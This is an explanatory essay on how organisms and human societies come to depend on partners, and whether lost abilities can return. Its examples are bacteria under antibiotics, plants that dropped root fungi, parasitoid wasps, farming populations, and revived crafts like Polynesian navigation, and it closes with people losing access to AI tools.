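When the medium contained the amino acid they could not make, the mutants grew at 0.90 per hour and ordinary cells at 0.84. If those rates held for a day, the ratio of mutants to ordinary cells would rise by a factor of e^(0.06 × 24), or about four. When the medium lacked the amino acid, the mutants had to live on what their neighbours leaked and grew at only 0.23 per hour, against 0.70 for ordinary cells. At those rates, the ratio would fall by a factor of about 80,000 in a day.

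A mutant grew more slowly when more of its nearest neighbours were also mutants, because they competed for the same leaked amino acids. Its growth fell by 7% to 12% for every 10% increase in their share. In a mathematical model, mutants could spread without an outside supply only if ordinary cells leaked more than a threshold amount. The Black Queen hypothesis explains why a well-supplied organism might lose a costly ability, but ordinary leakage between neighbours may be too small to start that loss.

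### Mutual dependence under stress

*Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability* (Pauli, Oña and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how dependence affects bacteria when conditions get worse. The experiment used two strains of *E. coli*, one with a deleted gene for making tryptophan and the other with a deleted gene for making tyrosine. In an earlier experiment, the two strains had evolved together and begun to produce extra amino acids for each other, which reduced their own growth.

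The researchers grew some of the bacteria as pairs that had to feed each other, and grew each strain separately with both amino acids supplied. Every 72 hours they moved a sample of each culture to fresh medium, 15 times in all, while gradually increasing the dose of one of four antibiotics. For each antibiotic, they kept 80 cultures of the pair and 80 of each single strain.

The pairs died out faster than either single strain under all four drugs. Ampicillin and kanamycin, which kill bacteria, wiped out every pair. Some pairs survived chloramphenicol and tetracycline, which mainly stop bacteria growing, but these pairs usually evolved less resistance than the single strains did.

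The pairs grew more slowly from the beginning and their populations were about 25% smaller, so they may have produced fewer resistant mutants. Pauli and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, partly because the gap nearly closed during the experiment under three of the four drugs and because *E. coli* mutates more often in smaller populations. The single strains also depended on a supply of the amino acid they could not make, but the antibiotic could not harm that supply. Each member of a pair relied on a partner exposed to the same drug.

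Mutual dependence also deepened. Among survivors of the chloramphenicol and tetracycline treatments, Pauli and colleagues compared pairs that had evolved together with new pairs made from strains that had evolved separately. When partners had to feed each other, the co-evolved pairs coped better with the antibiotic. When the researchers supplied both amino acids, the new pairs grew much better but the co-evolved pairs hardly benefited, so replacing what each partner supplied was no longer enough to free the other from that partner's effects.

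### Regaining independence

By the end of the experiment, after about 45 days, many cells of the tyrosine-dependent strain had regained the ability to grow without added tyrosine. They could not have repaired the missing gene, because the researchers had deleted it. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the cells either picked up a working copy from their partner or adapted another gene to replace it, but the study did not establish which.

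Recovery was significantly more common in the pairs than in the tyrosine-dependent strain grown alone. A cell had little to gain from making its own tyrosine when the experimenters supplied it, but much more when its partner was failing under antibiotics. The researchers also tested 540 colonies of the tryptophan-dependent strain, taken from 60 populations, and none could make tryptophan again. Two similar dependences, each created by deleting a single gene, therefore had very different chances of recovery.

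One strain's return to independence may also have eliminated its partner. In the pairs treated with tetracycline, Pauli and colleagues could no longer detect any tryptophan-dependent cells at the end. The independent strain had either outcompeted them or left them too rare to find. In the terms of the gradual disempowerment argument, the tryptophan-dependent bacteria still relied on a partner that no longer needed them.

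The other removal experiments gave the dependent organism little or no chance to evolve independence. Amoebae died soon after losing their bacteria. Kremer and colleagues point out that nobody can breed a line of *Asobara tabida* without *Wolbachia*, because cured females are sterile. Minter and colleagues measured growth over days, which was too short for a dependent *Paramecium* to recover a lost ability. The tyrosine-dependent bacteria had more time, since their partner kept feeding them as the antibiotic dose increased. Gradually reducing a partner's contribution over many generations would be a fairer test of whether these other dependences can be reversed.

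## Plants, fungi and wasps: which lost capacities came back

Some dependences have ended after millions of years, but in different ways. Most plants that abandoned their root fungi had found a substitute for them. Some microbes regained lost genes from their neighbours. Biologists found that certain parasitic wasps had probably never lost the ability to make fat, though they seemed to have regained it.

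### Plants that left their fungi

Most land plants get phosphorus and other nutrients from arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and spread fine threads through the soil. In return, the plants feed the fungi, which depend heavily on this food. *Susceptibility and plant immune control* reports that the fungi have partly or completely lost the ability to make fatty acids and get them from the plant. Plants depend less on the fungi, and 10–20% of plant species do not associate with them at all.

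Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, investigated how those plants manage. They mapped reports on 3,736 species of seed plants onto a family tree. They then used a statistical model to estimate how often lineages had gained or lost the fungi, allowing the rates to differ between parts of the tree. The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly had the fungi (99.6% likelihood). Since then, plants have completely lost them about 25 times.

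Nearly all the lasting losses occurred in plants that have a substitute for the fungi. Pines, for example, switched to a different kind of root fungus more than 200 million years ago. Other plants rely on nitrogen-fixing bacteria, steal nutrients from other plants or from fungi, or trap animals. Some grow cluster roots, dense tufts of fine rootlets that extract phosphorus from very poor soil. A model that linked losing the fungi to having a substitute fitted the data far better than one that treated the two as unrelated.

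Some plants acquired a substitute before losing the fungi, and the partnership then decayed because they no longer needed it. Others lost the fungi first and survived because a substitute evolved soon afterwards. Having neither was unstable in the model. Shifts back to relying on the fungi alone were about ten times as frequent as losses without a substitute, and all the surviving lineages with neither seemed to be less than 30 million years old. Werner and colleagues suggest that such plants either die out or quickly regain the fungi.

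Few of these plants became self-sufficient. A pine replaced one fungal partner with another, much as some cicadas replaced *Hodgkinia*, and a parasitic plant still needs its host. Plants with cluster roots come closest to independence, because they get nutrients through their own roots. But cluster roots are a new trait rather than the return of an ability that plants had before the partnership.

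Species that gain a substitute do not always lose the old partner, either. In *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025) found that carnivorous lineages had repeatedly lost the fungi, either when they became carnivorous or earlier. But one carnivorous plant, *Roridula gorgonias*, still has the genes for the partnership and still forms the branched structures through which plant and fungus exchange nutrients.

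### How reliable is the count?

Researchers infer these losses from living species, so errors in the family tree or in the records of which plants have fungi could change the result. Werner and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 alternative trees, and the number of losses typically varied by about eight either way. They also simulated errors in a quarter of the reports, both those that found fungi and those that found none, and reached much the same conclusions.

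The count of 25 is still, in a sense, a minimum because it includes only plants that gave up every arbuscular mycorrhizal fungus and survived long enough to leave descendants. Plants must have abandoned particular fungi much more often, and a lineage that lost its fungi and died out would probably not appear in the data.

The dates of these losses are less certain. Werner and colleagues placed the losses without a known substitute, including those in the cabbage order, within the last 30 million years. *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* cites a date of 88 to 97 million years ago for the loss in the cabbage family. If the older date is right, these plants have either managed without a substitute for a very long time or have one that biologists overlooked. At least one member of the family gets phosphate from a different group of fungi, which is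 some evidence for an overlooked substitute.

Earlier ancestors are even harder to reconstruct. *Evolutionary dynamics of mycorrhizal symbiosis in land plant diversification* examined 732 species of land plants with known fungi, plus 45 representing lineages without any. It found strong support for some fungal partnership in their common ancestor but could not determine which fungi were involved, and the absence of any partnership had comparable support.

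Genes offer a partial check on such reconstructions. *Comparative Phylogenomics Uncovers the Impact of Symbiotic Associations on Host Genome Evolution* found that many genes needed for the fungal partnership were missing from thale cress, a small plant of the cabbage family, and from seven distantly related species that also lack the fungi. The neighbouring genes were still in place, so incomplete sequencing probably does not explain the absence. These plants probably could not resume the partnership without rebuilding or replacing the missing genes.

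### Lost root nodules

Legumes and some of their relatives have root swellings called nodules, which house bacteria that convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. All plants with these nodules belong to one branch of the flowering plants, but only ten of that branch's 28 families include any. Biologists long thought that an early ancestor had acquired some preparatory change and that nodules had then evolved separately, perhaps as many as 16 times. On that view, most species without nodules had never had them.

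*Phylogenomics reveals multiple losses of nitrogen-fixing root nodule symbiosis* (Griesmann, Chang and colleagues, 2018) compared the genomes of 37 plants, 28 of them from this branch. The researchers looked for genes that every nodule-forming species had and most of the others on the branch lacked. A computer search found 121 candidates, but after checking them by hand, the researchers kept only *NIN*, which legumes need to start building nodules.

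Thirteen of the species on this branch do not form nodules, and ten have no working copy of *NIN*. Six have lost the gene entirely, and four have only fragments of it. The researchers concluded from the positions of these species on the family tree that plants had lost the gene at least eight times. The other three species still have *NIN* but have lost *RPG*, a gene that helps bacteria enter the root.

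The losses make it more likely that nodules evolved once, in the common ancestor of the whole branch, and that many descendants later lost them. But several origins remain possible. Plants outside the branch also have *NIN* but do not form nodules, so the gene must once have had another function. Some plants may also have stopped forming nodules for another reason and lost *NIN* afterwards.

Nodules supply a plant with nitrogen, but they use carbon that the plant could spend on growth. Legumes suppress nodules in nitrogen-rich soil, and if such conditions last, relaxed selection could destroy the genes for making them. Some bacteria also enter nodules and take the plant's food without supplying nitrogen. Griesmann and colleagues suggest that either nitrogen-rich soil or these bacteria could make the partnership a net loss for the plant. A plant without nodules can still take nitrogen from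 the soil, as most plants do, so it needs less of a substitute for its nitrogen-fixing bacteria than an aphid would need for *Buchnera*.

### Bacteria that stop forming nodules

The bacteria can also abandon the partnership. *Bradyrhizobium* lives in soil and enters the roots of legumes, and each new plant has to acquire it afresh. Sachs, Russell and Hollowell (2011), in *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum*, tested 75 strains from a wild California population on a local legume. They inferred from the strains' family tree that the bacteria had lost the ability to form nodules on this plant two to six times and gained it at least three times.

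*Bradyrhizobium* carries its genes for the partnership in a cluster that can move from one bacterium to another. The researchers tested for three stretches of DNA from this cluster and detected none of them in any strain that failed to form nodules. A lineage that has lost the whole cluster could get another from a neighbour. However, some lineages seem to have gone without it for a long time while living on the same roots as bacteria that had it, so having a source of the genes nearby was apparently not enough for them to regain it.

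Sachs and colleagues tested whether life without a host causes the loss by growing 14 strains in the laboratory for about 450 generations. Ten could form nodules at the start, but one later became contaminated and they excluded it. The remaining nine could all still form nodules at the end. Four of them had evolved faster growth, though, and two of those four gave plants only about a third of the growth benefit their ancestors had given.

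The experiment suggests that adapting to life without a host can make a bacterium a worse partner, but it did not reproduce the complete losses seen in nature. The bacteria had plenty of food, and the experiment lasted only 450 generations. Strains that could not form nodules grew no faster in the laboratory than those that could, so their advantage in the wild is unclear. They could already live alone and had lost the ability to cooperate.

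### How often do mutualisms break down?

In 2017, the ecologist Megan Frederickson argued that mutualisms break down less often than theory had predicted. Theorists had expected frequent breakdown because partners' interests rarely match completely, so a partner that takes the benefits without giving any in return should often do well.

The record of mycorrhizal fungi mostly supports this. Their partnership with plants has lasted more than 350 million years, and about 70% of the species that Werner and colleagues studied belong to lineages in which it is stable. They also cite family-tree studies of bacteria, which found that mutualists rarely stopped being mutualists and that those that did were more likely to return to living freely than to become parasites.

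Nodules have been less stable, with at least eight losses among only 13 species that lack them. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* adds that environmental changes can disrupt partnerships, as when invading ants upset the mutualism between African ants and acacia trees. Breakdown may therefore be generally rare but common where conditions change or the partner's service becomes easy to replace.

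A low rate of breakdown does not show that the partners cannot separate. They may stay together because both still do better that way.

### Amanita and the loss of decomposition

Most of the 500 or more species in the mushroom genus *Amanita*, which includes the red-and-white fly agaric, live on the roots of trees and other woody plants, which feed them sugar in exchange for nutrients. A few live independently and feed on dead plant matter, but no species is known to have returned to living this way after coming to depend on plant partners.

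Wolfe, Tulloss and Pringle (2012), in *The Irreversible Loss of a Decomposition Pathway Marks the Single Origin*, built a family tree of 108 species of *Amanita* and related fungi. All the species that live with plants came from one ancestor, and none of that ancestor's descendants on the tree had gone back to living alone.

These species have also lost genes for digesting cellulose, the main material in plant cell walls. Fungi need three kinds of enzyme to turn cellulose into sugar efficiently. The first two break up the long chains, and the third splits the short pieces that remain. Wolfe and colleagues looked for one well-studied gene of each kind. They found neither of the first two genes in any species that lives with plants, but many of those species still had the third. A fungus with only the third could use short pieces left by other microbes but could not break up the long chains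 itself.

The researchers then grew 14 species on sterile dead grass with no other source of carbon. The nine *Amanita* species that live with plants did not grow, while the free-living species did, though one grew very poorly. The nine could still break down protein, so they had lost only part of their ability to digest organic matter.

*Amanita inopinata*, the species that grew poorly, weakens the link between the missing genes and the dependence. It lacks all three cellulose genes, yet apparently lives without a plant partner. When Wolfe and colleagues put it with pine seedlings, it did not partner with them. It may have other enzymes or another source of food. Losing the genes therefore makes a return to independence harder, but not by itself impossible.

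It is also unclear whether the genes disappeared before the partnership or because of it. And the absence of returns in *Amanita* has the same weakness as in the fungus-farming ants, because all the species in the partnership inherited it from one ancestor.

An early family tree of mushrooms and their relatives suggested that several other lineages of root fungi had gone back to decomposing dead matter, but later work questioned this because the tree did not show clearly enough how the fungi were related. Better evidence of a return to living alone comes from other groups. Werner and colleagues cite free-living fungi whose ancestors were part of lichens, which are partnerships between fungi and algae or photosynthetic bacteria.

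Some organisms seem to have regained lost capacities using genes from other species. The single-celled *Trepomonas* lives freely but descends from parasites, and Forni and colleagues report that genes it acquired from bacteria appear to have made the change possible. They also describe yeasts that lost the genes for using the sugar galactose and regained them from other yeasts tens of millions of years later. In *Monocercomonoides*, bacterial genes took over a function the cell had depended on a partner to perform. A lineage that has lost a gene can sometimes recover its function if another organism has kept a copy.

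### The wasps that seemed to regain fat

Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, and the larvae eat the host and can take in a large store of fat from it. Most animals also turn spare sugar into fat, but in the early 1990s researchers found that adult parasitoids did not get fatter when they ate sugar.

Bertanne Visser and co-workers compared more than 90 insect species in *Loss of lipid synthesis as an evolutionary consequence of a parasitic lifestyle* (2010). Only parasitoids had apparently lost the ability to build up fat, and some parasitoid flies and a parasitoid beetle had lost it independently of the wasps. Among the wasps, the loss seemed to date back more than 200 million years. Yet a few wasps did gain fat, so the researchers concluded that the ability had returned at least three times. Most of these wasps could live on many kinds of host, and might not always have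 found one with plenty of fat.

The explanation was reasonable, but a complex pathway should have decayed beyond repair in that time. Later results also did not fit a simple pattern of loss and regain. *Variation in lipid synthesis, but genetic homogeneity, among Leptopilina parasitic wasp populations* reports that some populations of the wasp *Leptopilina heterotoma* collected in 2013 made fat and others did not. None of the populations collected in 2016 made fat. The researchers found no genetic differences among the populations in the two stretches of DNA they examined.

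Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, tested whether the wasps were switching the pathway on and off. They let daughters of the same mother develop in two species of fruit fly, one with about 63 micrograms of stored fat and the other with about 91. As adults, the wasps ate honey mixed with water containing a heavy form of hydrogen. If that hydrogen turned up in their fat, they must have made the fat themselves.

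Across 17 families, the wasps generally made fat after developing in the lean flies but did not after developing in the fat ones. To check that fat was the cause and not some other difference between the flies, the researchers also reared wasps in the normally fat species after keeping it lean on a low-sugar diet. Wasps from three of the four populations tested gained fat as adults. *Leptopilina heterotoma* had probably kept the ability to make fat and used it only when needed, rather than losing and regaining it.

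The earlier studies had missed this because they usually tested each wasp species on only one kind of host. Many also measured only whether the wasps got fatter, which would not reveal fat production in a wasp that burns fat as fast as it makes it.

### How an unused capacity can survive

An unused switch should itself decay. Visser and colleagues simulated how often a wasp would have to use it to keep it working. The amount of fat a simulated wasp stores depends on whether it makes its own:

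Without making fat: F

When making fat: N − c + (1 − k)F

F is the fat available from the host, and N is the sugar and other nutrients, measured by how much fat the wasp could make from them. Making fat has a cost c and reduces the host fat the wasp can absorb by a fraction k. Making fat is therefore worthwhile if

F < (N − c) / k

The simulations used c = 0.25 and k = 0.5. If N is 0.6, for example, a wasp should make fat when F is below 0.7.

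Each of 10,000 simulated wasps inherited a switch that mutations could damage. If the population always lived where host fat was plentiful, the switch decayed until it was correct only half the time, no better than chance. If the population met variable conditions about once every 100 generations, performance dropped at first, but after about 100,000 generations the switch was correct more than 90% of the time. Even one such generation in 1,000 kept it correct more than 75% of the time. The switches that survived had become less sensitive to mutation.

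The simulation covers the switch but not the genes that make the fat. Those genes may last because animals need fatty acids for more than storage. Visser and colleagues found apparently intact copies of two key genes in four other parasitoids, including a fly and a beetle, but did not test whether those insects turn the pathway on.

Despite this result, parasitoids may have lost some of their ability to make fat. *Parasitoids lack adult lipid accumulation, despite functioning fatty acid biosynthesis machinery* cites 48 experiments from 28 studies in which adults failed to build up fat. Many species may still be able to make fatty acids but no longer make enough to store. Forni and colleagues note that nobody has formally tested most of the species for a switch like the one in *Leptopilina*.

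### Silent or destroyed?

An organism still has a silent capacity but does not use it, while a destroyed capacity has lost parts it needs to work. The two look the same as long as a partner or host supplies the need, but taking the supply away can show which it is. The wasps began making fat in lean hosts, whereas *Amanita* species that live with plants could not grow on dead grass. Similarly, a team that always writes software with AI can find out what it still knows by working without AI for a while.

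An organism may fail a test for a capacity it still has, because the conditions are wrong or the test is too short. Wasps tested for years in a single kind of host seemed to have lost a capacity that they still had. Genes provide separate evidence. If a necessary gene is missing while its neighbours are intact, as with *NIN*, the old capacity is probably gone, though another gene might still take over the missing gene's role.

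Intact genes are harder to interpret because they may have survived for another function. Lupins no longer form a partnership with mycorrhizal fungi, but they still have three genes that the partnership requires, because their root nodules require the same genes. Keeping these genes would make it easier for lupins to regain the fungi, but it does not mean they could do so now.

A capacity can also be partly silent and partly destroyed. Birds have had no teeth for tens of millions of years, yet Forni and colleagues describe how researchers have induced chicken embryos to begin forming them. The early steps still work, probably because feathers and scales use some of the same genes. But the teeth have no enamel or dentine, because the genes for those materials have decayed.

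## Human dependence on farming, and crafts lost and recovered

People depend on farming almost as completely as the fungus-farming ants do, but for a different reason. There are more than eight billion people, and wild food could feed only a tiny fraction of them. Farming changed some human genes, such as those that let many adults digest milk, yet a healthy person can still live on game, fish, nuts and roots.

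### Why a band can go back and a nation cannot

Farming produces more food than foraging (hunting, gathering and fishing) from the same land. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis*, a comparison of small-scale societies, found that farmers use less land than an equal number of foragers. A community that takes up farming can therefore raise more children, and after enough generations it has more members than the wild food around it could support. Fields also replace the woods and marshes where that food grew. The families can then no longer all live by hunting, even if they all still know how.

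The Rhineland in western Germany gives a sense of scale. Zimmermann, Hilpert and Wendt (2009) estimated its population in several periods from houses, graves and Roman villas, and from written records for 1800. Schmidt, Hilpert and colleagues (2021), in *Approaching prehistoric demography*, used a related method for foragers across western and central Europe at the end of the last ice age. All these densities include the empty land between settlements:

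| Population | Period | People per km² | Hectares per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, western and central Europe | 14,000–11,700 years ago | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| First farmers, Rhineland | 5250–5050 BC | 0.6 | 167 |
| Iron Age, Rhineland | 600–475 BC | 1.8 | 56 |
| Roman Rhineland | AD 150–200 | 14.4 | 7 |
| Rhineland in 1800 | AD 1800 | 80 | 1.25 |

The foragers in the first row lived in a colder climate, so they are a poor guide to how many people foraging could support later. *Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning* used records of more recent foragers to estimate that the Earth would hold 6.1 million people, give or take two million, if everyone foraged. That is about 0.05 people per square kilometre of land outside Antarctica and Greenland, or 20 square kilometres per person.

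If F is the density that foraging can support and D is the present density, the largest share of people who could return to foraging is

F / D

Schmidt and colleagues take 43 people as a typical size for a group of foragers. At 0.05 people per square kilometre, such a group needs about 860 square kilometres. The first Rhineland farmers numbered roughly 23,000 in a region of 38,000 square kilometres, and their main settlement areas took up only 6% of it. The remaining land could have supported about 40 groups of foragers. Any one group of that size could therefore have given up farming for foraging, but there was only enough land for about 8% of the population to do so at the same time.

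By 1800, about 2.1 million people lived in a region of 26,000 square kilometres. Foraging could have fed some 1,300 of them, or one in 1,600. Even if the land had been ten times as rich in wild food as the world average, only one in 160 could have returned to foraging. Shrinking the population to the density of foragers first would have taken more than 700 years at a steady decline of 1% a year, and a faster return would have meant mass starvation.

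Farmers gradually lost the option of returning to hunting and gathering. Schmidt and colleagues cite calculations that the first farmers needed about 2.35 hectares each for crops, animals and buildings, and had 11.8 hectares each in their settlement areas, leaving plenty of land for hunting and gathering. Zimmermann and colleagues found that dairying, ploughs and manure had little effect on central European population levels over the following millennia. The big population increase in the Rhineland came under Roman rule.

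People do not automatically return to foraging when their population falls. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate a density of about one person per square kilometre between AD 530 and 670, after the western Roman Empire had collapsed. That estimate covers a larger area than their Roman one. People still farmed. They had fields, animals and seed, and there were about 20 times as many of them as wild food alone could support.

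Modern cities depend on fossil fuel as well as farming. A forager uses about 120 watts, all of it from food, while people in the most developed countries use more than 10,000 watts each, according to *Extra-metabolic energy use and the rise in human hyper-density* (Burger, Weinberger and Marquet, 2017). Many cities use more energy than plants could capture on the same area of land, and they import the difference, mostly as fossil fuel. Dhaka, the densest city in the paper's data, had 44,000 people per square kilometre. Feeding that many people by foraging would take about 880,000 square kilometres, roughly six times the area of Bangladesh.

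### Did Neolithic Britain give up cereals?

Some farming communities seem to have at least partly given up growing crops. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argued that people in Britain took up cereals around 4000 BC but lived mainly by herding from about 3300 BC until crop growing surged again around 1500 BC.

Stevens and Fuller's evidence was more than 700 radiocarbon dates on charred crops and wild food plants. A radiocarbon date is a range of probable ages, and adding many ranges produces a curve that should rise and fall with the number of people leaving remains. In a reply to critics, *Alternative strategies to agriculture* (2015), Stevens and Fuller estimated that the population of mainland Britain had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level by 2350 BC. The number of dates on wild plants fell to 30% of its earlier level, but the number on cereals fell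 to 13% and then almost to zero. Stevens and Fuller infer that the remaining people relied more on hazelnuts and other wild foods and moved around with their animals.

They think the climate was the main cause. From about 3500 BC the weather became colder and wetter, which would have reduced harvests and spoiled stored grain. Wheat disappeared first. Barley tolerates cold better, and people on the Scottish islands, where it was the main crop, kept growing it until at least 2850 BC.

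Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tested this account against plant remains from Scotland. Bishop listed mainland sites with cereals from the period when farming had supposedly stopped, and argued that there were too few excavated settlements and too few dates to support such a broad conclusion. Stevens and Fuller replied that most of these sites had no more than about ten grains, which may have slipped down from later layers. In their own collection, 19% of the crop remains they had taken for prehistoric dated from 500 BC or later. They accepted that people on the Scottish mainland may have grown cereals until about 3000 BC, and that two later dates were possible evidence of some farming after that.

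One disputed site, Lairg in northern Scotland, had produced more than 3,500 grains, but Stevens and Fuller doubted their age. *Recession or Resilience* (2023) reconstructed the area's vegetation history using 20 radiocarbon dates. It concluded that people at Lairg kept growing cereals through the supposed collapse, probably because they already relied on barley and used well-drained ground. ScARF's *Agriculture and Domestic Husbandry*, part of a research framework for Scottish archaeology, calls the case for a general collapse "robustly and persuasively challenged".

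In any case, a lack of charred grain is weak evidence that people did not eat grain. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* reports chemical traces of wheat in Scottish pots from about 3600 to 3300 BC, in a region where charred wheat is almost unknown. Rowley-Conwy, Gron and colleagues (2020), in *The Earliest Farming in Britain*, point out that a single fire can char a thousand seeds in moments, so one sample is a poor guide to what people usually ate.

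The fall in population has better support. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* notes that many migrants from the continent, whom archaeologists call Beaker people after their pots, later settled in Britain without leaving signs of large-scale fighting. This would make sense if few people were living there, though the paper's case rests partly on the same kind of radiocarbon curves. Pollen provides more independent evidence, and *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) describes forest growing back over farmland in northern France, southern Sweden and Denmark at various times between about 3100 and 2500 BC.

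The evidence suggests that many communities in mainland Britain greatly reduced cereal growing, and that some gave it up for centuries. Others, especially in Scotland, did not. People also kept their cattle, so Britain did not return to living entirely on wild food.

### What made a return possible

Britain's first farmers had alternatives that a modern nation lacks. They had never stopped gathering hazelnuts and fruit, and their animals could produce milk and meat from grass, without grain. Rowley-Conwy and colleagues found that milk fats dominate the residues in the earliest farmers' pots, so herding was already well established when the harvests began to fail. The population was also small for the amount of land, and it shrank further.

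That fall in population may have been the main harm. If the population shrank to a quarter of its size over a thousand years, the average decline was about 0.14% a year, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. But the radiocarbon curves cannot show whether the decline was gradual or happened in a few famines.

Cereal growing returned with the Beaker people, who came from places where it had never stopped. Even if every British community had lost its seed and its knowledge of cultivation, both still existed across the Channel. The yeasts that regained their galactose genes from other yeasts recovered in a similar way.

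The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are a clearer case of a complete return to foraging. They descend from Polynesian farmers whose tropical crops would not grow in the islands' cold climate. They lived on seals, fish, shellfish, birds and wild plants, and numbered about 2,000 when Europeans arrived in 1791. Because the sea supplied most of their food, they could live at roughly two people per square kilometre, more than three times the density of the first Rhineland farmers. But at that density, the Rhineland would have held only one-fortieth of its 1800 population.

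The Mlabri, a few hundred people who until recently lived by foraging in the forests of northern Thailand, may be another case. *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* (Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues, 2005) reports so little genetic variation among them that they probably descend from a handful of founders who lived 500 to 1,000 years ago. Their language is related to those of neighbouring farmers, so the researchers concluded that the founders had left a farming community. Other researchers have questioned this, because genetic evidence that the group was once tiny doesn't establish how it got its food.

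In both cases the group that returned was small and had wild food available from the start. Their knowledge of fishing and hunting also mattered, because people who had never done either would have struggled to start when their crops failed.

### How people inherit a skill

Children inherit genes whether or not anyone in the family uses them, but no child is born able to hunt, plough or read, so a skill continues only if somebody in each generation learns it. This usually requires a teacher. Written instructions can only partly replace one, because writers leave out what they assume everyone knows. Learners also need the right tools and materials, which for a farmer include living seed, and a reason to spend years practising, such as pay, respect or hunger.

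If any of these is missing for long enough, the skill disappears. If nobody learns a craft from today, and its youngest practitioner is 25 and lives to 85, the last person who knows it will die in 60 years. An unused gene, by contrast, may still work after hundreds of thousands of years.

Skills also spread more easily than genes, which pass only from parent to child. A good teacher can train dozens of unrelated adults, who can then teach others. A community can therefore regain a skill from outsiders within a few years, if some of them still have it.

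### Skill loss in Tasmania

People can also lose skills they might still want. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Older archaeological layers on the island contain bone tools and fish remains, but both had disappeared by about 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians and did not eat scaly fish.

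The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills. In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, but a few get lucky or have a good idea and do better than their model. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

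Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical learner falls short, and β measures how much learners differ from one another. A skill that is hard to copy has a high α. The average stays level or improves only if N is at least

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

About 620 learners are enough if α is seven times β, but about 4,550 are needed if it is nine times β. Perhaps 4,000 people lived in Tasmania before Europeans arrived, so in this example they would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians could also have learned from people on the mainland.

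Critics have challenged the model and the history. Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that foragers' toolkits depend more on their environment than on their numbers, and that the Tasmanians' tools suited the life they led. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. If children mostly learn from their own parents, a larger population helps much less. Vaesen and colleagues also found that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not consistently link larger populations to more complex tools.

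The Tasmanians may simply have given up what was no longer worth the effort. Seals and shellfish could have been a better source of food than fish, and bone points may have been useful mainly for working skins in a colder period. Some of the missing tools, such as boomerangs, may never have been used on the island.

Henrich's explanation resembles Muller's ratchet, a form of genetic decay in which a small, isolated population loses something useful by chance. His critics' explanation is closer to relaxed selection, in which a population loses what it no longer needs. The Tasmanian evidence does not show which was more important. Either way, contact with a larger group would have made a lost skill easier to recover, because somebody there would probably have kept it.

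### Navigators who brought a skill back

For centuries, Polynesians sailed thousands of kilometres between islands without instruments. They steered by where particular stars rise and set on the horizon, by the direction of ocean swells, and by birds and clouds that indicate land. By the 1970s, no Hawaiian knew how to make such a voyage.

A few people on Satawal, a small island in Micronesia, still practised traditional navigation. One was Mau Piailug, who had learned from his grandfather as a child. In 1976 he guided the *Hōkūleʻa*, a newly built canoe of traditional design, from Hawaii to Tahiti, a month-long journey of about 4,000 kilometres. Piailug worried that young people on Satawal were losing interest in navigation, and he agreed to teach outsiders.

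One of his students, Nainoa Thompson, navigated the same canoe to Tahiti and back in 1980, which no Hawaiian had done for centuries. Thompson learned from Piailug, but he also studied the stars in a planetarium and worked out his own system, because they follow different paths over Hawaii than over Satawal. Piailug formally initiated Thompson and several other Hawaiians as master navigators in 2007.

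Besides Piailug, the revival needed a canoe and people who badly wanted to learn. Many Hawaiians saw the voyages as a way to recover a culture that colonial rule had suppressed. If the revival had begun a few decades later, after the last navigators on Satawal had died, the learners would have had to rely on written accounts and trial and error at sea.

The US Navy had a much easier task when it revived navigation by the sun and stars. Sailors can find their position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant and looking up the result in printed tables. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in this method in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It began teaching the method again in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals.

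The gap had lasted less than twenty years, so many serving officers had learned the method as students. The tables were still in print, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had gone on teaching the subject. The Navy had therefore lost little of the skill and could restore it easily. However, the new lessons at first lasted only a few hours, which was hardly enough to make anyone good at the method they introduced.

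### How fast a skill can spread again

A society can lose a skill within a generation or two, far faster than a species usually loses a gene, but it can also recover the skill from very few people. Hawaiians learned to navigate from a man whose island lay thousands of kilometres away, whereas plants that have lost the *NIN* gene cannot learn to form nodules from a neighbour that still has it.

A craft takes longer to recover when fewer experts remain. If each expert can train three others in five years, their number quadruples every five years. One expert would become about 1,000 after 25 years and about a million after 50, while 1,000 experts would become about a million in 25. One expert was enough to revive Pacific voyaging because nobody's survival depended on it and a handful of new navigators counted as success. But a country that suddenly needed a million people to grow food by hand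 could not wait 25 years.

Recovering a skill does not undo a dependence caused by population size. Even if a few teachers taught everyone in the Rhineland to forage, nearly all of the population would still need farms, because foraging could not feed that many people.

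## What happens when people lose access to AI

Most people who use AI have used it for only a few years, and many still work with colleagues who learned the job without it. They should therefore find it easier to recover a lost skill than the Hawaiian navigators did. Researchers can test this by taking AI away, much as biologists removed the bacteria from amoebae and wasps. Many studies have measured how much worse people perform immediately afterwards, but few have lasted long enough to show whether they improve again with practice.

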